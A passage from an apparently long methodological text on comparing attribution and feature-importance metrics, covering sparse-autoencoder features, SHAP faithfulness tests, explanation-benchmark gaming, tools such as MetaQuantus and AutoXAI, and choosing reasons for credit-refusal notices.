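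The choice of altered prompt adds to the instability. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to produce a ranking without one. They compute gradients for several paraphrases of the same prompt and look for directions that the gradients share. On twelve tasks in two small models, they report results comparable to or better than those of attribution patching and its variants. Their main test still replaces activations with those from an altered prompt, so the evaluation still depends on that choice.

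### Scoring sparse-autoencoder features

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter but not what they represent. As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes, automated circuit methods don't yet interpret the components they find. A single number inside a model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in the activations that each match one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a few of these directions:

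x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + constant

Each direction dᵢ is a feature of the model's internal state rather than of its input. The number aᵢ is the feature's strength on the current text, and it is zero for most features. To label a feature, researchers usually look at the texts that activate it most strongly.

MIB also tested whether such features capture known concepts, like the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. If they do, swapping a concept's features between two prompts should change the model's answer in a predictable way. When the concept was the chosen answer to an easy science question, the swap had the predicted effect 70% of the time on average with sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2 and 82% with the model's ordinary activation values. A method that learned its directions from the concept itself reached 88%. Across the benchmark, the autoencoder features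 were generally no better than the ordinary values.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested importance scores for these features. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and the probe was 76% accurate. They kept the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences.

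They computed each feature's average SHAP score for the probe, then steered GPT-2 by slightly strengthening the feature at the last token. They measured the effect as the change in the difference between GPT-2's logits ("wonderful" minus "awful"). The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects.

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
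| Weight in the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, small neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, small neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |

A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ranks. None of the SHAP or Integrated Gradients correlations for direction was statistically significant. The linear probe's weights alone predicted direction much better.

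SHAP's failure on direction follows largely from how the study averaged the scores. For a linear probe, the average score of feature i is

wᵢ · (average strength in 2,000 test sentences − average strength in 100 reference sentences)

where wᵢ is its weight. Both groups are random samples of sentences from the same collection, so the gap between them is mostly chance and can have either sign. If a feature has a weight of 2 and average strengths of 0.48 and 0.50, its score is −0.04, even though strengthening it moves the probe towards "positive". The weight is also a slope, which is the right quantity for predicting the effect of a small push.

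The scores also describe how the probe uses the features, and GPT-2, where the effects were measured, may use them differently. The evidence covers one model, one layer and one task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, no correlation was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But 20 features are too few to detect correlations of this size reliably, and the average over the ten draws was close to the result for all 116 features.

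Agreement between metrics was a poor guide to their accuracy here. On the neural-network probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects.

Scores for single sentences pose a different problem, because inactive features can distort the comparison between metrics. Only about 23 of the 116 features are active in a typical sentence, and removing an inactive one has no effect. Across all features, local SHAP scores predicted the size of removal effects far better than average scores did (mean correlations of 0.41 and −0.27). Among active features alone, that advantage disappeared (0.20 and 0.29), though local scores still predicted the direction of the effects better. Comparisons of metrics on such features should therefore leave out the inactive ones.

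Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, close to chance. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. The position of the edit may also explain the gap. They read the features at the last token, and the added clause always came at the end, while a deleted word could be anywhere.

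### Why readable labels mislead

A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, not what it does to the output. A metric that ranks a feature labelled "praise for a film" first for a positive prediction can therefore look right and still be wrong. A model can represent praise but make little use of it at that point, just as the scan classifier could receive an image of a lesion and rely on the hospital's mark. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, the strengths of the 20 features with the largest SHAP scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 with whether a sentence contained a sentiment word. Someone choosing features by their labels would probably have picked different ones.

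People also mistake plausibility for faithfulness when the features are ordinary words. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared three methods on a sentiment classifier and judged Integrated Gradients highly faithful. It highlighted words like "wonderful" and "engaging", while a method based on attention often highlighted punctuation and a marker at the start of the text. Kancharla defined faithfulness as how far the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction and did not test it by removing them. The classifier may well rely on "wonderful", but the comparison shows only which method's highlights looked most plausible.

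With sparse-autoencoder features, the analyst can hide the labels until they have both the scores and the steering results. The test should include some low-scoring features whose labels sound relevant and some high-scoring ones whose labels don't. It should also compare each steered run with one in which the autoencoder reconstructs the activation without steering, because reconstruction errors also change the output. If strengthening a low-scoring "praise" feature changes the output as much as strengthening the top-ranked features does, its score was too low; if the output doesn't change, the label was a poor reason to expect a high score.

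## Running and reporting a comparison: reasons for a refused loan

Comparing importance metrics involves many small decisions, such as how many samples to draw and which faithfulness test to trust. Someone who makes these decisions after seeing the explanations can steer the result towards a favourite, perhaps without noticing. A comparison is easier to trust if the team works in this order:

1. Write down who will use the scores, for which decision, and what the scores will claim about the model.
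2. Choose the candidate metrics, their settings, the baseline and the tests before looking at any explanation.
3. Add a random ranking of the features to the candidates.
4. Repeat the calculations with new random seeds, slightly altered inputs and retrained models.
5. Compare the finalists on cases that played no part in choosing their settings.
6. Report the result with the choices behind it, including any metrics or tests that disagreed.

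The claim in step 1 has to be specific enough to test. "Income mattered" is too vague, but a team can run the model to check whether "raising this applicant's income to the average would lower the predicted risk more than changing any other single feature". Without such a claim, the team has no grounds for choosing between comprehensiveness and infidelity, which can rank explanations differently, and may settle on whichever test gives the best score to the metric it already likes.

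### Why the tests and settings come first

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far someone can raise a test result without improving the explanations. They put a text classifier inside a wrapper with a second network, trained to recognise whether an input is a complete text, only the words listed in an explanation, or the text without those words. The wrapper returns the classifier's own answer for a complete text, full confidence in that answer for the listed words alone, and zero confidence in it for the remaining words.

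The classifier's accuracy on complete texts barely changed. Its F1 score stayed at 92.4 on film reviews and fell by about one point at most on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. But comprehensiveness rose sharply for every method of choosing the words, including random choice.

| Words chosen by | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, wrapped | MultiRC, original | MultiRC, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
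| The model's attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

With the wrapper, random words score higher than LIME does without it. Some rows in the paper's tables are identical for different datasets, which suggests copying errors, but the MultiRC figures aren't repeated and show the same pattern.

A team that compares several metrics on one finished model cannot use this trick, so the result doesn't make its comparison worthless. But comprehensiveness scores from different models aren't comparable, because a model that happens to lose confidence whenever it reads a fragment will make any explanation look comprehensive. A supplier who controls both the model and the test could also produce an excellent score on purpose.

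Hsia and colleagues also beat EVAL-X, a test meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. EVAL-X trains a separate model on texts with random words missing, then checks whether that model can recover the right label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues took only the predicted label from the classifier and highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The separate model was 83.7% accurate on these words, which was close enough to the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews to pass.

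The random ranking in step 3 provides a baseline for these scores. On MultiRC, deleting a random tenth of the words lowered the original model's confidence by 0.10, which is more than a third of the 0.28 score for attention weights. If a metric can't clearly beat the random ranking, the team should not use it, however well it compares with the other candidates.

### Checking that a test gives steady results

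Choosing the tests in advance is little help if a test's results change for no good reason. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built software called MetaQuantus that checks for this by making small and large changes to the image or the network. A small change, such as multiplying each weight by a random number very close to 1, leaves the predicted class the same, so a good test should rank the importance metrics in the same order as before. A large change alters the predicted class, so a good test should give a worse result for the explanation of the original class.

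The table gives their results from ranking three importance metrics with two faithfulness tests on ImageNet photographs. Pixel-flipping is a form of deletion curve.

| Test | Metric kept its rank after a small change to the image | After a small change to the network | Result worsened after a large change to the image | After a large change to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 34% | 33% | 47% | 55% |
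| Pixel-flipping | 71% | 72% | 57% | 86% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from the fact that two random orders of three metrics agree on average on one position in three. By this standard, faithfulness correlation did no better than chance on these photographs, but it did well in Selbæk and Hammer's experiments on tabular data. A test's reliability evidently depends on the data and settings, so a team should check that reliability on its own model.

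Hedström and colleagues combine their checks into one score and report that no test reached the maximum of 1. That maximum may be unattainable because one component is the average p-value from comparing a test's results before and after small changes. If the two sets of results differ only by random noise, p-values average about 0.5.

They also acknowledge that consistency doesn't show that a test measures the right thing. The complexity test ranked the three metrics in the same order after every small change, although it doesn't measure faithfulness.

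### Random samples, retrained models and lucky winners

The importance scores vary too. A common way to estimate Shapley values is to average each feature's contribution over a random sample of feature orders. In the model f = 3·x1 + 4·x2·x3, the exact values are (3, 2, 2), but x2 adds 4 in some orders and nothing in others. With ten random orders, x2 or x3 scores higher than x1 in about 11% of runs. With 100 orders, the chance of this is below one in a million.

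LIME's random copies of the input cause the same problem. With a very wide neighbourhood on this model, each score has a standard error of about 2/√n for n copies. The error is about 0.2 with 100 copies and 0.1 with 400. It comes entirely from the interaction between x2 and x3, so models with stronger interactions need more copies. The team should increase the number of copies until the ranking stops changing between seeds, and report a tie if two features are still too close to separate.

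Differences between seeds are always errors, because the model, the input and the question have stayed the same. Scores may also differ after a model is retrained, and faithful scores should differ if the old and new models rely on different features. A bank or hospital that retrains its model every month still needs to know about these differences, since people may receive different reasons although nothing about them has changed. If the scores jump after a small change to the input, the metric may be at fault or the model may behave differently for the changed input.

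Step 5 guards against choosing a setting that scored best by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good settings, and each setting's average test result has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best-looking setting will appear about 0.037 better than it is, on average. That advantage should disappear on new cases.

### Letting software choose

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, describe AutoXAI, a program that recommends an explanation method. The user says what to explain and which properties matter. The program picks out the compatible methods, searches for good settings for each, and ranks the results by a weighted total:

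total = (1/c) · Σ wᵢ·sᵢ

Here c is the number of tests, sᵢ is the rescaled result on test i, and wᵢ is the weight the user gives that test.

In the AutoXAI example, a neural network predicts the progress of diabetes in 442 patients from ten features. The imagined users, a data scientist and a doctor, give fidelity a weight of 2, robustness to small input changes 1 and brevity 0.5. AutoXAI ranks LIME above Kernel SHAP at every explanation length. The last column below gives LIME's totals recalculated without the brevity term.

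| Features shown by LIME | Robustness | Fidelity | Brevity | Total | Total without brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.35 | 1.023 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.019 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.963 | 1.41 |

The winning explanation shows the doctor one feature out of ten and has the lowest fidelity of the three. If the users had given brevity a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.5, the three-feature version would have won, and with a weight below about 0.22, the five-feature version would have. A doctor probably wouldn't have a firm opinion on a difference as small as 0.02. Cugny and colleagues do advise users to look at explanations of several lengths before deciding.

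SHAP may also have ranked low because of the chosen test. AutoXAI tests fidelity by measuring infidelity under random noise, which favours slopes over contributions such as SHAP's if the noise is small. Cugny and colleagues suggest instead that the model made little use of relationships between features, or used them differently from how SHAP detected them. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

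AutoXAI's main advantage is speed. Two shortcuts reduce the time needed to measure LIME's robustness from 488 seconds to about one, with a similar result, so a team could try far more settings than it would by hand. This makes the program useful for tuning metrics used to answer the same question. However, it ranks methods by the same total it tuned them to maximise, so the team still needs to confirm the winner on fresh cases.

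Silva proposes checking the criteria in order instead of adding up their scores. The analyst checks that an explanation is faithful, then that it is robust, and only then that it is useful to people. This way, being short and clear can't make up for an explanation's poor fidelity. The method doesn't settle what to do when two faithfulness tests disagree, which Silva lists as an open problem.

### What to report

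Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use local attributions. It asks researchers to state the mathematical choices that determine the scores, which the survey groups under five headings:

- the value function, which defines the model's output when some features are absent
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input, for methods such as Integrated Gradients
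- the distribution of altered inputs, for methods such as LIME
- the conservation rule, meaning the quantity that some methods preserve as they pass scores back through a network.

With this information, a reader can repeat the calculation and see which question it answered. Reporting a choice doesn't justify it, though. A blood pressure of zero is a bad baseline even if the study reports it. The checklist is designed for scores that explain single predictions, not global metrics such as permutation importance.

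A comparison report should give the number of settings the team tried, the random ranking's results and the variation between runs. It should also describe disagreements between metrics in terms a reader can use, such as "Occlusion and the Shapley value named the same top feature for 83 of 100 new scans. In most of the other 17, two features acted together." If the report gives only the winner, readers will assume the other metrics agreed with it.

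### The duty to explain a refusal

When an American lender refuses credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a notice giving the principal reasons, so the lender has to choose an explanation method that can identify them. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

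The rules don't prescribe a method for finding the reasons, but the official interpretation gives two examples. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or just above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

The duty survived recent changes to the rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator, said in 2022 that the duty applied fully to decisions made by complex algorithms, then withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with much else. A final rule in 2026 removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, even without intent. Shanklin and colleagues report that the rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

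They identify two purposes for the notices. Lenders who must explain their decisions should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants should learn where they fell short so that they can improve or correct an error in their records. Both purposes require reasons that are true of the model. A plausible but unfaithful notice could name a permitted factor when the model had relied on a forbidden one.

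### The Wells Fargo procedure

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to find the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from a model that predicts the probability p that an applicant will default. They work with the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because models of this kind are usually fitted on that scale. The procedure has four steps:

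1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Combine closely related features into groups, such as several measures of missed payments.
3. Divide the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and the reference among the groups, using Shapley values with the reference as the baseline.
4. Name the groups with the largest values as the reasons.

For m groups, the calculation needs the model's output for 2ᵐ combinations of the two applicants' values. Five groups need 32 runs and 20 need about a million, so the bank can calculate the values exactly, without sampling error.

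Nair and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated records of 50,000 customers, using a neural network that refuses anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 29.4%. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for 59% of the difference from the reference, and recent credit inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit, accounted for 36%. A notice that gives two reasons would list these.

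Grouping related features shortens the list and helps to avoid unrealistic combinations of them, but it also changes the results. For another refused applicant, the value for credit history rose from 1.57 to 1.79 when the researchers grouped the other features, even though credit history itself stayed ungrouped. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values, so a lender can't calculate it by adding up ordinary SHAP scores. The paper also points out that a large value for a group about card borrowing doesn't establish whether the lender should give the reason as a high balance, a low limit or the share of the limit in use.

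### Why the baseline should lie near the approval line

Nair and colleagues built the reference applicant in the demonstration from the 75th percentile of each feature, which gave a predicted risk of only 1.6%. On the log-odds scale, the reference is at −4.12, the approval line at −1.10 and the refused applicant at −0.88. The Shapley values therefore divide up a difference of 3.24, of which 3.02, or 93%, lies between the reference and the approval line. They mostly explain why this person is riskier than an excellent applicant, but the person wants to know why they were refused a loan, and many people who are riskier than an excellent applicant are approved.

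Using a reference more similar to the applicant can change the main reason for the refusal. The applicant had three credit inquiries in the past year, which together contributed 1.01 to the log-odds. The effect is nearly linear, so each inquiry adds about 0.34. With two inquiries instead of three, the applicant's predicted risk would be about 23%, and the model would approve the loan. If the bank used an otherwise identical applicant with two inquiries as the reference, inquiries would account for the whole difference and credit history for none of it.

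Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval line because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The regulator's example of people at or slightly above the passing score supports this, as does the aim of telling applicants where they fell short.

Choosing a reference "near the line" still leaves open which point to use. Nair and colleagues consider using the closest approved point to each applicant, which would show the smallest change that leads to approval. They note that the position of the line is an estimate, and that a reference that differs for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. They also suggest looking for the closest point while changing only what the applicant can realistically improve. An applicant can reduce a card balance within months, but lengthening a short credit history takes years.

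A single average of people just above the line would be easier to defend as equal treatment. But that average may have a combination of feature values that no real person has, and if features interact, its predicted risk may not be near the line. The bank should therefore run the model on its reference to check the predicted risk before using it. It could also compare the applicant with several real people near the line and average the results, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* does with its references.

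### When two faults act together

Changing the baseline doesn't settle how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (heavy use of available credit) raise a model's log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The applicant has all four factors and the reference has none.

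The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally between credit history and utilisation, so each scores 2, while missed payments score 3 and inquiries 2.5. A notice that gives two reasons therefore lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting missed payments or inquiries would. If the utilisation figure is a mistake in the credit file, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

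This seems a good argument for ranking factors by occlusion, which measures the effect of correcting each one alone. Shanklin and colleagues then reverse the example so that either fault is enough to trigger the whole penalty of 4. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so occlusion gives both a score of zero.

| Factor | Shapley value, in both versions | Corrected alone, if the penalty needs both faults | Corrected alone, if either fault triggers it |
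|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in both versions, although the applicant should respond differently. Fixing one fault removes the penalty in the both-faults version, but the applicant has to fix both in the either-fault version. Occlusion distinguishes the two versions, but it can miss a large penalty. If the penalty in the either-fault version were 8 instead of 4, credit history and utilisation would have Shapley values of 4 each and would be the two reasons on the notice, but their occlusion scores would still be zero.

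A lender could instead judge the notice as a whole, by how far the log-odds would fall if the applicant corrected everything listed in it. This is comprehensiveness, with the reference applicant's values as the replacements. The table shows the result for every possible pair of reasons, with the penalty again set to 4.

| Reasons on the notice | Fall if the penalty needs both faults | Fall if either fault triggers it |
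|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | **5.5** |
| Credit history and utilisation | 4 | 4 |
| Missed payments and one of the interacting faults | **7** | 3 |
| Inquiries and one of the interacting faults | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Average of a randomly chosen pair | 6.08 | 3.42 |

When the penalty applies only if both faults are present, the Shapley notice does worse than a random pair. The occlusion notice does worst of all because it names both interacting faults, and correcting the second gains nothing once correcting the first has removed the penalty. The best notice names one of these faults and missed payments. When either fault triggers the penalty, both metrics choose the best pair.

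Searching directly for the best pair is easy with few factors, since four factors allow only six pairs. But this method is right only if the notice claims that correcting all the named factors together would help most. An applicant who can correct only one factor needs to know the effect of correcting each one alone. The search can also end in a tie, as it does here between credit history and utilisation, and the lender must then decide which to name.

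### Which choices remain open

A bank could apply the protocol to its notices by first writing down the claim, for example that the named factors did most to separate this applicant from people just above the approval line. Before looking at any notices, it would fix the reference, the groups, the number of reasons and the rule for joint effects. It would then use past refusals it had set aside to compare the reasons given by each candidate rule for choosing reasons with randomly chosen ones, and count how often each rule's reasons change when it retrains the model.

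Nair and colleagues use two refused applicants to show how the procedure works, but they did not run a comparison of this kind. They judge the results partly by how easy they are to explain. They trained two networks with similar accuracy and forced one to treat, for example, more missed payments as riskier. They explained only the constrained network's decisions, so their results can't show whether the other network would have produced the same reasons.

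They do give good reasons for preferring the constrained network. Without the constraint, a model might lower someone's predicted risk because they missed another payment, and a faithful explanation would have to report that absurd result. They also object to models whose predictions jump, such as decision trees, because two nearly identical applicants can get very different predictions. This would be especially awkward if the reference were close to the approval cutoff.

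The rules Shanklin and colleagues cite support using a reference near the approval line more clearly than any treatment of joint effects. The duty to disclose every principal reason doesn't define how much of a joint penalty a factor must account for to be "principal". Dividing the penalty among factors suits a notice that reports shares of responsibility, while correcting one factor at a time suits a notice that helps people find errors. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who ranks reasons by Shapley value has to justify that choice, but they don't offer an alternative rule.

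In the meantime, a lender can calculate both sets of scores for every refusal. If both lead to the same reasons, the choice between them doesn't affect that applicant's notice. If they lead to different reasons, the lender can look for an interaction and name the factors involved when one fault is enough to explain a large penalty or two are needed to cause it. The regulations don't require lenders to describe how factors combine, but a sentence such as "your short credit history counted against you because your card balances were also high" would tell the applicant how they did, which a ranking of separate factors can't.
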